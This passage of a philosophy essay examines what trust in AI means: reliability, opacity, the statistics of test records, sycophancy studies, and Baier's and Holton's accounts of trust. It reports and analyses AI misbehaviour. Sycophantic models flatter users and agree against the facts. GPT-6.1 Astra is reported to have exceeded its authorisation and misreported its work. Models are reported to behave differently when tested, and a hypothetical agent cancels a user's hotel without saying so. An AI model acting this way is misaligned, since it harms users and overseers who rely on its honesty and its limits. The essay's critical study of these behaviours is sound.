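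Ferrario's position on checks that save more than they cost is less clear. He writes that high trust can come from "optimizing" monitoring, and by that standard the daytime doctor does well, because her check reduces the cost of each case from 50 to 15. But he also says that trust and monitoring are opposed, and by that standard she would trust the tool more if she stopped checking and lost the saving of 35. He could resolve this conflict by saying that trust is opposed only to wasted monitoring. Bob would still count as less trusting than his colleagues, because they get equally good results with less effort.

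Efficiency can also conflict with appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system may get good results without relying on it appropriately. That person is merely complying, because they have not told the system's right answers from its wrong ones. The review also reports recent evidence that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

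When the tool is right 99.5% of the time, it makes five errors in 1,000 scans. Checking every scan costs 5,000 and catches four of the errors, which saves 4,000. The doctor who checks comes closer to appropriate reliance but pays 1,000 more overall than the doctor who doesn't. Ferrario accepts that even well-calibrated reliance will sometimes lead to mistakes, because AI systems work with probabilities. His account does not settle which doctor trusts the tool more, since one relies on it more appropriately and the other more efficiently. On the narrow definition, they trust it equally if both believe it is right 99.5% of the time.

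## What justifies confidence in an AI system's reliability

The comparison of costs used an assumed figure for the scan tool's reliability, but a doctor needs a source for that figure. If trust is confidence in reliability, how well justified it is depends on the grounds for that confidence.

Confidence in a system is hard to justify when nobody can follow how it reaches its results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, build on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's account of this condition, *opacity*. They define a process as opaque to someone who cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result, and as *essentially* opaque if human limits make such access and checking impossible. They wrote mainly about computer simulations, but the definition also fits deep neural networks, which a scan tool is likely to use. According to Durán and Pozzi, no person or team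 could stop such a network in mid-calculation and fully explain its state.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing an AI system's results. Supporters of *transparency* want to see how the system produces its results. Supporters of *computational reliabilism* think that believing an opaque system's results can be justified if there is good evidence that the system mostly produces correct ones.

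### Seeing how a result comes about

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) opposes the demand for transparency, which it describes as the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown her, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and she has reason to believe that account. She need not see every step. A program called LIME, for example, builds a simple model of how another system behaves in similar cases. If the system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. A similar program for the scan tool could shade the part of the image that most affected the result. Shading on a pale spot in the lung would show the doctor where to look, while shading on the printed label in the corner would give her good reason to ignore the result.

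This gives her a reason specific to the patient in front of her, which an average success rate does not. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* describes reliance on opaque AI systems as "blind". Scientists constantly depend on results they cannot check, but those results normally come from colleagues who can take responsibility for them, which an AI system cannot do.

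Durán and Pozzi object that the explaining program may itself be biased, incomplete or rigged. A second program could explain the first, but it would raise the same doubt. They argue that researchers can stop this regress either by working back to a program simple enough for people to inspect, which Durán and Pozzi consider impractical, or by taking some program on faith. They also point out that an accurate explanation may accompany a wrong result. For example, a system may classify a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm wide, even though the patient does not have melanoma.

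Another way to stop the regress is to test the explainer. Engineers could train a scan tool to rely on the label in the corner and see whether the explainer shades that label. If the explainer passed many such tests, a doctor would have grounds for believing it without a second explainer. But those grounds would be a record of correct results, the kind of evidence reliabilists use.

### Reliability indicators

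Computational reliabilism adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which is likely to make another good cup tomorrow, unlike an unreliable machine that made one by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps.

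Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for reasons, and they name four sources for them:

- verification and validation;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models of the same thing agree;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger, because they rest on mathematics. Each source also has to be reliable, so each needs its own support, and they say they cannot answer where this chain ends. Computational reliabilism therefore also has a regress, though perhaps a less troubling one, because the chain soon reaches statistics and X-ray physics, which have long track records that do not depend on any AI system.

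In his later work, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*. A hospital could use them to assess the scan tool.

- *Technical performance* covers how people built, tested and maintain the system. The hospital would ask whether the company tested the tool on images it had not used in training, how many hospitals they came from, and what the tool does with a blurred image. Durán's example of failure here is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers did not test its software thoroughly. Its error messages were cryptic and it had no backup to contain a software fault, and patients received overdoses.
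- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how well the system fits the knowledge of its field. Someone had to decide which training images showed a "suspect" chest. The hospital would ask who did this, how often radiologists disagreed with each other, and whether biopsies bore them out.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers scrutiny by other people, through independent trials, replication and argument. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, whose system picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for them.

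*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes complementarity as a further indicator, roughly meaning that a person and an AI system do better together than either alone. This is evidence about the pair. If a doctor catches all of a scan tool's errors, their joint results will look excellent, but another doctor who trusted the tool because of those results might catch none.

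Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough to justify confidence in an AI system. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that it would rank a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group 95.4% of the time. Durán reads the score more loosely, as correct classification in about 95% of cases. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies that the network's output justifies believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them.

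The example leaves it unclear what the indicators are for, though few people would want a court to use the network. If they are evidence that a system is mostly right, a wide enough test could replace most of them, and the problem with the face classifier is that 1,850 photos are a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere. If they are required in their own right, even a classifier that was right everywhere would not justify belief without them. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, which suggests that the indicators are evidence, but his treatment of the classifier suggests that they are more than that.

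The theory also lacks a standard for how much evidence is enough. Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict, so two hospitals could examine the same file on the scan tool and reach opposite conclusions. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the handful of indicators that happen to be available count for too much. They also define a reliable algorithm as one that gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not". A scan tool that was right in 51 of 100 cases would meet that definition, although no hospital should accept its results without reviewing them.

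### Baron, Fan and Robertson

In 2025 three philosophers argued in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* over whether a good record is enough. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, answered the common claim that people need explainable AI because they cannot trust AI without it. Baron also explained his reasoning on Australian radio, in the *Philosopher's Zone* episode *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). It can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

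1. Some kinds of trust involve expecting goodwill or moral commitment from the trustee. They are reasonable only if the trustor understands why the trustee acts as it does, so they require explainability.
2. Those kinds of trust do not suit present AI systems, which lack the minds they would need for goodwill or moral commitment.
3. The kinds of trust that do suit AI involve relying on a system and, for instance, not constantly questioning it.
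4. A good record can make both the reliance and the unquestioning attitude reasonable, even if nobody can explain the system.
5. Therefore, explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust that suits AI.

The fourth premise matters most for reliability. Baron supports it by pointing out that people can measure a system's accuracy without knowing what happens inside it. They can compare its outputs with the facts, and can do so separately for patients in America, Australia and Europe. He imagines an alien device that recommends recipes. If its recommendations kept matching someone's tastes, that person could reasonably rely on it, though nobody could explain it even in principle. Baron accepts that an explanation would make reliance easier.

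Baron and Durán differ on the alien device, although neither requires an explanation. The device has a track record, but nobody knows who built it, how they tested it or what knowledge went into it, so it would do badly on most of Durán's indicators.

Ning Fan replied to Baron in a short paper, *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Fan holds that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson argues that, given a sound inductive basis, Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, but this falls short of claiming that Baron has won the dispute.

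An argument from opacity to Fan's conclusion might run as follows:

1. Trust in a system is appropriate only if someone can tell why it has succeeded so far.
2. Nobody can tell this about an opaque system.
3. Therefore, trust in an opaque system is not appropriate.

The first premise is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and it was reasonable for their patients to take it. A weaker premise is harder to dismiss, namely that inferring future success from past success requires some idea of which changes would matter. People of all ages had taken aspirin in many countries, so its record already covered most of the changes they were likely to encounter. A scan tool may have been on the market for only a year and used with only two kinds of scanner. Whether Baron or Fan is right about the tool depends largely on what its record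 covers, and how much a record can support can partly be calculated.

### What 300 correct results support

Suppose a hospital tests the scan tool on 300 of its own scans and finds no errors. The tool could still make errors on other scans. If it were wrong in 1% of cases, its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make that result even less likely. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out error rates above about 1%. It does not rule out a rate of 0.5%, since a tool with that rate would get all 300 right more than one time in five.

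"95% confidence" here means that a tool with an error rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this tool has a 95% chance of being more than 99% accurate, because that chance also depends on how accurate such tools usually are.

If a test of *n* independent cases finds no errors, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

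| Scans tested, with no errors | Error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 478 | 0.625% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The fourth row matches the 99.375% threshold at which, with the earlier costs, checking stopped being worthwhile. A doctor who wanted to stop checking based on a test alone would therefore need about 478 scans without an error. The tool in the running example does make errors, and if its 95% accuracy came from a test of 100 scans with five errors, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. If the test had 50 errors in 1,000 scans, the true rate could be as high as just over 6%.

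These figures assume independent cases. If the 300 scans came from 60 patients, five from each, and the tool treated all the scans of one patient alike, the hospital would effectively have 60 cases and could only rule out error rates above 4.9%. The figures also assume that nobody selected the result from several tests. Suppose a company has 20 versions of the tool, each with an error rate of 1%, and tests each on a different set of 300 scans. The chance that at least one version makes no errors is about 63%, and the company could advertise only that result. Durán similarly warns that developers can manufacture accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

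### A new scanner and different patients

Even an honest test is evidence about future scans only if they resemble the ones tested. Suppose all 300 test scans came from the old scanner, and the hospital then buys a second scanner from another company that produces slightly darker images. The tool is wrong on 20% of these. If each scanner takes half the images and the error rate on the old one is 1%, the overall error rate is now 10.5%, even though every result in the original test was correct.

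A change of patients can do similar damage even if the tool performs exactly as before on each kind of patient. Imagine a tool that misses one sick patient in ten but never raises a false alarm. In a screening clinic where one patient in 100 is sick, it is wrong in 0.1% of cases and has about a 74% chance of making no errors in 300 scans. On a ward where half the patients are sick, the same tool is wrong in 5% of cases. A 300-scan test at the clinic would probably have included only about three sick patients, so it could hardly have revealed how often the tool misses them.

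An average can also hide how weak the evidence is for a group that the test included. If 15 of the 300 scans were of children, the test as a whole rules out error rates above 1%, but for children it rules out only rates above 18%.

Durán describes such systems as only "locally" reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He reports that it was successful in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. Durán also cites reports that many of the claims for the system were inflated, and the doctors may have disagreed with it only because treatment differs between countries. Even so, a South Korean hospital could not have determined from American results whether the system would be reliable there.

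Baron can reply that the hospital should widen the record by testing the tool on the new scanner, on the ward and on children. This works for changes that somebody has thought of. But patients and equipment differ in countless ways, and just ten yes-or-no differences make 1,024 combinations. Ruling out an error rate above 1% in each would take more than 300,000 scans. Nobody does this, because people who know about lungs and X-rays can say that brightness probably matters and the day of the week probably doesn't. Durán counts this kind of knowledge among his indicators, and it makes the record more useful. However, it helps less with neural networks than with older instruments. Microscope makers can use optics to work out when an image will blur, but the makers of a scan tool have no comparable theory of when it will fail. This may be why Duede argues that the usual grounds for believing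 in the reliability of instruments and experts do not carry over to deep learning.

A hospital can still notice a large change quickly. If the tool's error rate on the new scanner is 20%, a doctor who carefully checks 14 of its scans has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one error. Finding none would make an error rate that high unlikely, but showing that the tool was safe to use unchecked would again take hundreds of scans. These checks don't help with a system that behaves differently when tested.

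Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may keep relying on a generally reliable system after it has told one cancer patient that he is healthy. If the system has a known error rate, one such error in 1,000 scans is about as many as doctors should expect, or fewer, and barely changes the estimated rate. But if he was also the first patient scanned on a new scanner, doctors have good reason to stop and test the system.

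### What an explanation would add

An explanation can reveal a weakness before it causes errors. If an explainer kept shading the word "portable" in the corner of the image, the doctor could discover the portable-scan shortcut described earlier. She would then know that the tool would do badly once the outpatient clinic started using a portable scanner. She could not have learned this from even a long record of the tool's use on the wards. She might also need to check fewer scans, since she would know which ones to distrust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) likewise connect the value of explanations with the need to monitor a medical system while using it.

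However, an explanation does not supply an error rate. A tool may base its reading on the right part of the lung and still be wrong one time in five, which only a comparison with the patients' real diagnoses will show. Finding one shortcut also does not prove that there are no others. A doctor should normally choose a tool with excellent test results on patients like hers and no explanation over one with a convincing explanation and no test results. If her patients are about to change, the choice is harder, and she would do well to ask for both test results and an explanation.

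People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* reviews four papers arguing that trust in algorithms does not require explanations, and finds that responsible use of AI might still require them. In an example from Baron's radio interview, the Australian government tells someone that she owes a large welfare debt but can only add that an AI system worked it out, so she has no way to challenge the decision. She may accept that the system is right 99 times in 100, but to show that it is wrong about her, she needs to know which of her payments it counted.

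## When a reliable system does not serve its user's goals

A system that is right 99 times in 100 can still serve its user badly if its few errors occur where they do her the most harm. Only the number of errors matters under the narrow reliability definition, while their effect on her plans also matters under the goal-attainment definition. The two definitions differ most when somebody else profits from the errors.

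In an invented example, two AI assistants handle bills, bookings and purchases for a woman who runs a small shop, and each gets 10 tasks in 1,000 wrong. In 10 of the 1,000 tasks, her interests conflict with the provider's. For instance, she asks whether she needs extra insurance, and the provider earns a commission if she buys it. An error in one of these tasks costs her 500, while an error in any other task costs her 10. The first assistant's errors are spread randomly across all the tasks, while the second's all occur in the conflict tasks.

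| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99% | 99% |
| Expected errors in the 10 conflict tasks | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected errors in the other 990 tasks | 9.9 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 50 + 99 = 149 | 5,000 |

The second assistant costs her about 34 times as much as the first. A tester who counts errors on randomly chosen tasks cannot tell them apart, because each assistant gets 10 of the 1,000 tasks wrong.

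A defender of the narrow definition can answer that reliability always means reliability at a stated function under stated conditions. Under the condition that the provider stands to gain, the first assistant is still right 99% of the time and the second is never right. This is a good answer because it describes the difference without mentioning anyone's intentions. But the tester has to know that these ten tasks belong together, and a question about insurance looks much like one about train times until he asks who earns what from the answer.

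### Whose goals count

Counting errors requires first deciding whose goals matter, and the table uses the shopkeeper's. The provider might count differently. If it built the second assistant to sell insurance, the assistant behaves as intended in all ten conflict tasks. Someone who defines trust as confidence that a system will behave as intended would then have to score it at 1,000 out of 1,000.

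Lee and See's definition counts only the trustor's goals. People seem to trust systems that favor them. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people put more trust in self-driving cars that protect their passengers than in ones that protect pedestrians, and that they are less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. A passenger can therefore trust a car, in Lee and See's sense, because it protects passengers over pedestrians, which gives pedestrians reason to fear it.

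The user's own goals can conflict too. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was in the right. At that moment she wants to hear that she was, but if she also wants her sister at her wedding, her interests may lie in hearing that she owes an apology. The company that runs the chatbot wants her to come back tomorrow, and the model's designers may have trained it to give answers that users rate highly. If the chatbot says she was right, it gives her the answer she wants and suits the company and the designers, but it works against her interests.

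A flatterer serves a user's goals perfectly if those goals are whatever she wishes for at the moment. If her goals are instead her interests, someone has to judge what those are, and a chatbot that overruled its users for their own good would soon do things like answer a request for a cake recipe with advice about sugar. A more workable test is whether she would still value the answer if she learned that her sister would have received the same one.

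Chatbots do sometimes give both sides the same answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, presented a model with 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. The model told both parties that they were not at fault in about 25% of the conflicts when it had no special instructions, and in about 63% when it was instructed to put agreement first. The woman presumably wanted to know how she had behaved, and she cannot learn that from an answer she would have received anyway.

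### Sycophancy and trust

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate their users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found it in all kinds of requests for personal advice. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, the systems sided with the writer 51% of the time.

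In one of their experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version had instructions to treat the participant's conduct as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified. Those who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to make amends. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again.

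Participants also trusted the approving model more, as Cheng and colleagues found using Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. The 2025 version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues under the same title, gives the individual questions and results. Performance trust, which included whether the model "is dependable", was 8% higher for the approving model, and moral trust, which included whether it "has goodwill", was 9% higher. So participants rated the model higher on both dependability and goodwill because the researchers had told it to take their side.

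The comparison has two weaknesses, which Cheng and colleagues partly acknowledge. There was no neutral version, so the results could reflect distrust of an AI system that condemns people as much as trust in one that flatters them. Also, no one established who had been at fault in the real quarrels, so the disapproving version may have given equally poor advice. Two further experiments avoid the second problem. Their 1,605 participants imagined themselves in disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the person they were playing, and these participants also reported more trust in a reply that took their side.

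In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, participants trusted a flattering reply less if they believed an AI system had written it, but it influenced their judgement as much as one they attributed to a person. A study of warnings reports a similar result in its title, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

Naveed and Fain ran the experiments that come closest to the case of the two assistants. They made four versions of one model by changing only its standing instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions, but their results differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing them to accept a wrong answer.

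| Instructions | Right on neutral questions | Right after pressure from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree, even against the facts | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so scores can be compared only within a column. A buyer who saw only the neutral scores would think the four versions were interchangeable.

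Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one version of the model, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Trust averaged 4.26 out of 5 for the version without special instructions, and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from it. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.73. Participants could not have known which version resisted pressure best, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. The instructions also changed the model's manner, and participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the others, so they may have objected to its tone rather than to its disagreement.

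Tone seems to affect whether users trust a model that agrees with them. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 participants in which agreeing with the user increased trust if the model's tone was neutral, but made the model seem less authentic and lowered trust if it was already complimenting the user. This suggests that some users notice flattery when there is enough of it.

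A sycophantic system can also mislead without making any errors, so counting its false statements would not detect the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a chatbot to help them discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers must be multiples of four, and the chatbot offers 8, 12 and 16. All three fit the real rule, so none is an error, but together they make her more confident in her wrong guess. Only 5.9% of participants who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of participants who received random examples of it.

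*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy does less harm than all this implies. The study gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a pool of 30, including investments, donations and forecasts. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved choices away from people's initial leanings and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

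A still more sycophantic version did less to move people away from their leanings, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot seems to have supplied enough new information to outweigh its bias. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering AI system with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering system with no AI system. A biased adviser can be better than no adviser but worse than a candid one. The shopkeeper's second assistant might likewise be worth having for its 990 correct answers.

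### Agreement about decisions and agreement about reasons

Flattery would be a simpler problem if people always preferred an adviser who agreed with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that they don't. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed each of them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

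- The first recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend.
- The second also recommended the party, but because it would be good for the participant's reputation.
- The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the third kind, which shared their values but opposed the expected decision, in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. Many people who want advice may therefore want someone who shares their values to challenge them. However, Park and colleagues inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values friendship may still have meant to stay at home, in which case the third adviser agreed with her.

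The preference disappeared when participants chose an adviser for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what it would do, and no adviser was reliably more popular than the others. Participants became more reluctant to use any of them as the adviser's power grew. They declined all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them in the same tasks. They were less willing to let an adviser act than to consult it even when it shared both their values and their presumed decision. The study did not ask about trust, but this difference is what one would expect under Mayer and colleagues' definition, which requires a willingness to be vulnerable.

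### GPT-6.1 Astra and behaviour in tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, and less reliable when explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

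These accounts rely on one *Wall Street Journal* report about tests OpenAI ran itself, so outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the faults were. But OpenAI canceled a product launch over them, which is some reason to believe they were real. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will look for the cause and use the same base model for later versions.

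Unlike in the insurance example, a reliable system can fail to serve its user's goals without anyone profiting from its faults. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to book a train to Leeds for under 60 pounds. The agent finds that his account is short, cancels his hotel to free the money, books the train and reports only the booking. On a test of task completion, this would count as a success. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how OpenAI had to weigh a similar trade-off between a model's persistence with difficult tasks and the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. A company that measured only how many tasks its model finished would count some of these faults as improvements.

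Inaccurate reports also make a system's reliability harder to judge. A doctor can compare a scan tool's results with her patients' later diagnoses. Someone who hands a task to an agent may have little evidence except the agent's own account, and if that account leaves out the cancelled hotel, the evidence on which he bases his trust will too.

More testing helps only if a system behaves in tests as it does in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models can recognise when they are being tested. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests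 without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of the behaviour.

That influence could work in either direction. A model might attack more freely in a simulation because no real victim would suffer, or it might keep to the rules because an examiner is watching. As an example of the second case, suppose the shopkeeper's second assistant errs on conflict tasks only when it is not being tested. A tester who knew to try those tasks would still find ten correct answers out of ten. More varied tests could reveal an ordinary gap in a track record, such as a scan tool's failure on a new scanner, but here they would only make the tester more confident of the wrong figure. He would have to examine what the assistant did in real use, or make his tests impossible to distinguish from real use.

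### Two roles for benevolence

If test results can mislead in these ways, the shopkeeper has reason to ask whether the assistant and its provider are on her side. Such benevolence could matter to trust in two ways. It has an *evidential* role if it helps to predict what a system will do in untested cases. It has a *constitutive* role if expecting benevolence is part of what trust is, so that someone who expects the right behaviour but not benevolence does not trust the system, however accurate her expectation. Someone who defines trust as confidence in reliability can accept the evidential role but must reject the constitutive one.

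Such evidence can be valuable, as the two assistants show. Suppose, as in the earlier cost comparison, that a check costs 5 and catches 80% of errors. Checking all 1,000 of the second assistant's tasks would cost the shopkeeper 5,000 and save her 4,000, so she would do better not to check at all. But if she knows where the provider's interests conflict with hers, she can check only those ten tasks, at a cost of 50, and still save 4,000. Ten such checks on the first assistant would leave her 10 worse off on average. So if she doesn't know which assistant she has, the ten checks are worth making if she thinks the chance that it is the second is more than about 1 in 400. Learning that the provider earns a commission could easily raise her estimate that far, even though it isn't evidence about the assistant's overall reliability.

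Apparent benevolence can be poor evidence of actual benevolence. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw more goodwill in the system that was more likely to mislead them. The designers' intentions, which Lee and See treat as the source of a machine's purpose, are a better but imperfect guide. OpenAI built a model that misreported its work, presumably without intending to. The shopkeeper would learn more from how the provider earns its money, what it rewarded the assistant for in training, and what the assistant has done when helping her was bad for the provider.

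All of this supports the evidential role. The experiments and the Astra decision show that overall reliability can hide failures that matter to users, and that knowing what a system tends to pursue can help to find them. They do not show that trust consists partly in expecting goodwill, because in every case the harm lay in what the system did or advised. The ratings of moral trust show only that people form opinions about a system's goodwill. A defender of the narrow definition can treat those opinions as predictions, often poor ones, of how the system will behave.

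Only cases in which behaviour is the same and the motive differs could support the view that benevolence is part of trust itself, and not just evidence of how a system will behave. For example, two more assistants might give identical answers to every question the shopkeeper will ever ask. One comes from a company that cares about its customers, and the other from a company that would cheat them if it did not fear a regulator who inspects every transaction. On the narrow definition, she has equal reason to trust both. If goodwill is essential to trust, as many philosophers hold, she can properly trust only the first. She might prefer the first anyway in case the regulator closes, but that is a worry about future behaviour, so benevolence is again only evidence.

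## Why many philosophers say trust is more than reliance

The view that trust requires goodwill comes from philosophers who were thinking about dealings between people. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier complained that moral philosophers had no general account of trust, although almost every kind of cooperation depends on it. She asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them, and much of the later debate starts from her answer.

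### Disappointment and betrayal

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but Baier holds that he would not have let them down or betrayed them. They depended on his habits rather than on any goodwill towards them, so they could rely on his walk without trusting him.

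Another of her examples is a shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Local people may have no choice but to keep shopping there. They no longer trust their fellow customers, but they can rely on those customers' fear of the new security guards. They may also rely on the shopkeeper to take precautions because he wants to protect his profits, while also trusting him to want them unharmed.

Philosophers often use this contrast to tell trust from reliance. A person trusts someone, rather than merely relying on him, if his failure could betray her and not just disappoint her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a strict version: "Reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust." It adds that not every philosopher accepts this.

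Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill, towards the trustor. A person who trusts someone gives him the chance to harm her and is confident that he won't take it. She need not have decided to do this, and Baier (1997) explained in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* that possible betrayals don't have to cross the trustor's mind. In 1986 Baier had already used the example of a newborn, who accepts milk without suspecting poison, and held that no account of trust should make it depend on concepts or abilities that a baby lacks.

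### Goodwill and its limits

Baier proposes that goodwill is what trust adds to reliance. Her later lectures, *Trust*, describe trust as a feeling together with a belief, usually implicit, in the trustee's goodwill and competence. This belief makes the trustor willing to remain in the trustee's power.

In 1996, the philosopher Karen Jones put more weight on the feeling. For her, trust is optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the person will act well because someone is counting on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as saying that such optimism "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". For example, when a friend is an hour late for dinner, a man who trusts her might assume that her train has broken down. If he distrusted her, he might conclude that she doesn't care about his feelings.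 This helps explain why trusting people can be slow to notice that someone is deceiving them.

Baier's examples show that goodwill is not enough to make someone trustworthy. A babysitter paints the nursery purple while the parents are out because he thinks it will look better. He means well, but they trusted him with the child, not the decoration. Baier therefore offered a second definition, in which trusting means letting someone look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. This discretion can be useful. She recalls village postmen who read her postcards, told her that her relatives were about to arrive, and delivered her mail to a new address without instructions because they knew her plans. But discretion is also dangerous, because a person can use it to pass off a harmful act as an honest mistake.

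It is less clear that trust always requires goodwill towards the trustor. Baier mentions parents who trust a separated spouse with their child, and soldiers who raise a white flag and trust their enemies not to fire. The spouse may want the child to be happy without wishing the other parent well. Baier allows that the goodwill may be minimal, but if an enemy's decision not to shoot a soldier who has surrendered counts as goodwill towards him, "goodwill" means little more than not wanting to do a particular kind of harm.

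The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Richard Holton, who pointed out in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Suppose he writes to a widow that he has lost his wallet abroad and needs 500 pounds to get home. His plan works only if she is kind. She could hand the letter to the police, but he doesn't expect her to, so he appears to meet Baier's first definition by accepting vulnerability to a possible but unexpected lack of goodwill. He also appears to meet Jones's definition, because he is optimistic about her kindness and expects that the thought of a stranded man counting on her will move her. Yet it would be strange to say that he trusts her. Baier's second definition handles the case better, because he wants the widow's money and isn't leaving anything of his own in her care.

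### Holton's participant stance

Holton argues instead that trust is reliance from a *participant stance*. The idea goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted treating someone as a person whose conduct can merit resentment or gratitude with treating him as something to manage or predict. On Holton's account, a trustor is ready to feel betrayed if the trustee fails her and grateful if he doesn't. The trickster, by contrast, treats the widow as something to manage. If she saw through the letter, he would be annoyed, but he could hardly complain that she had wronged him.

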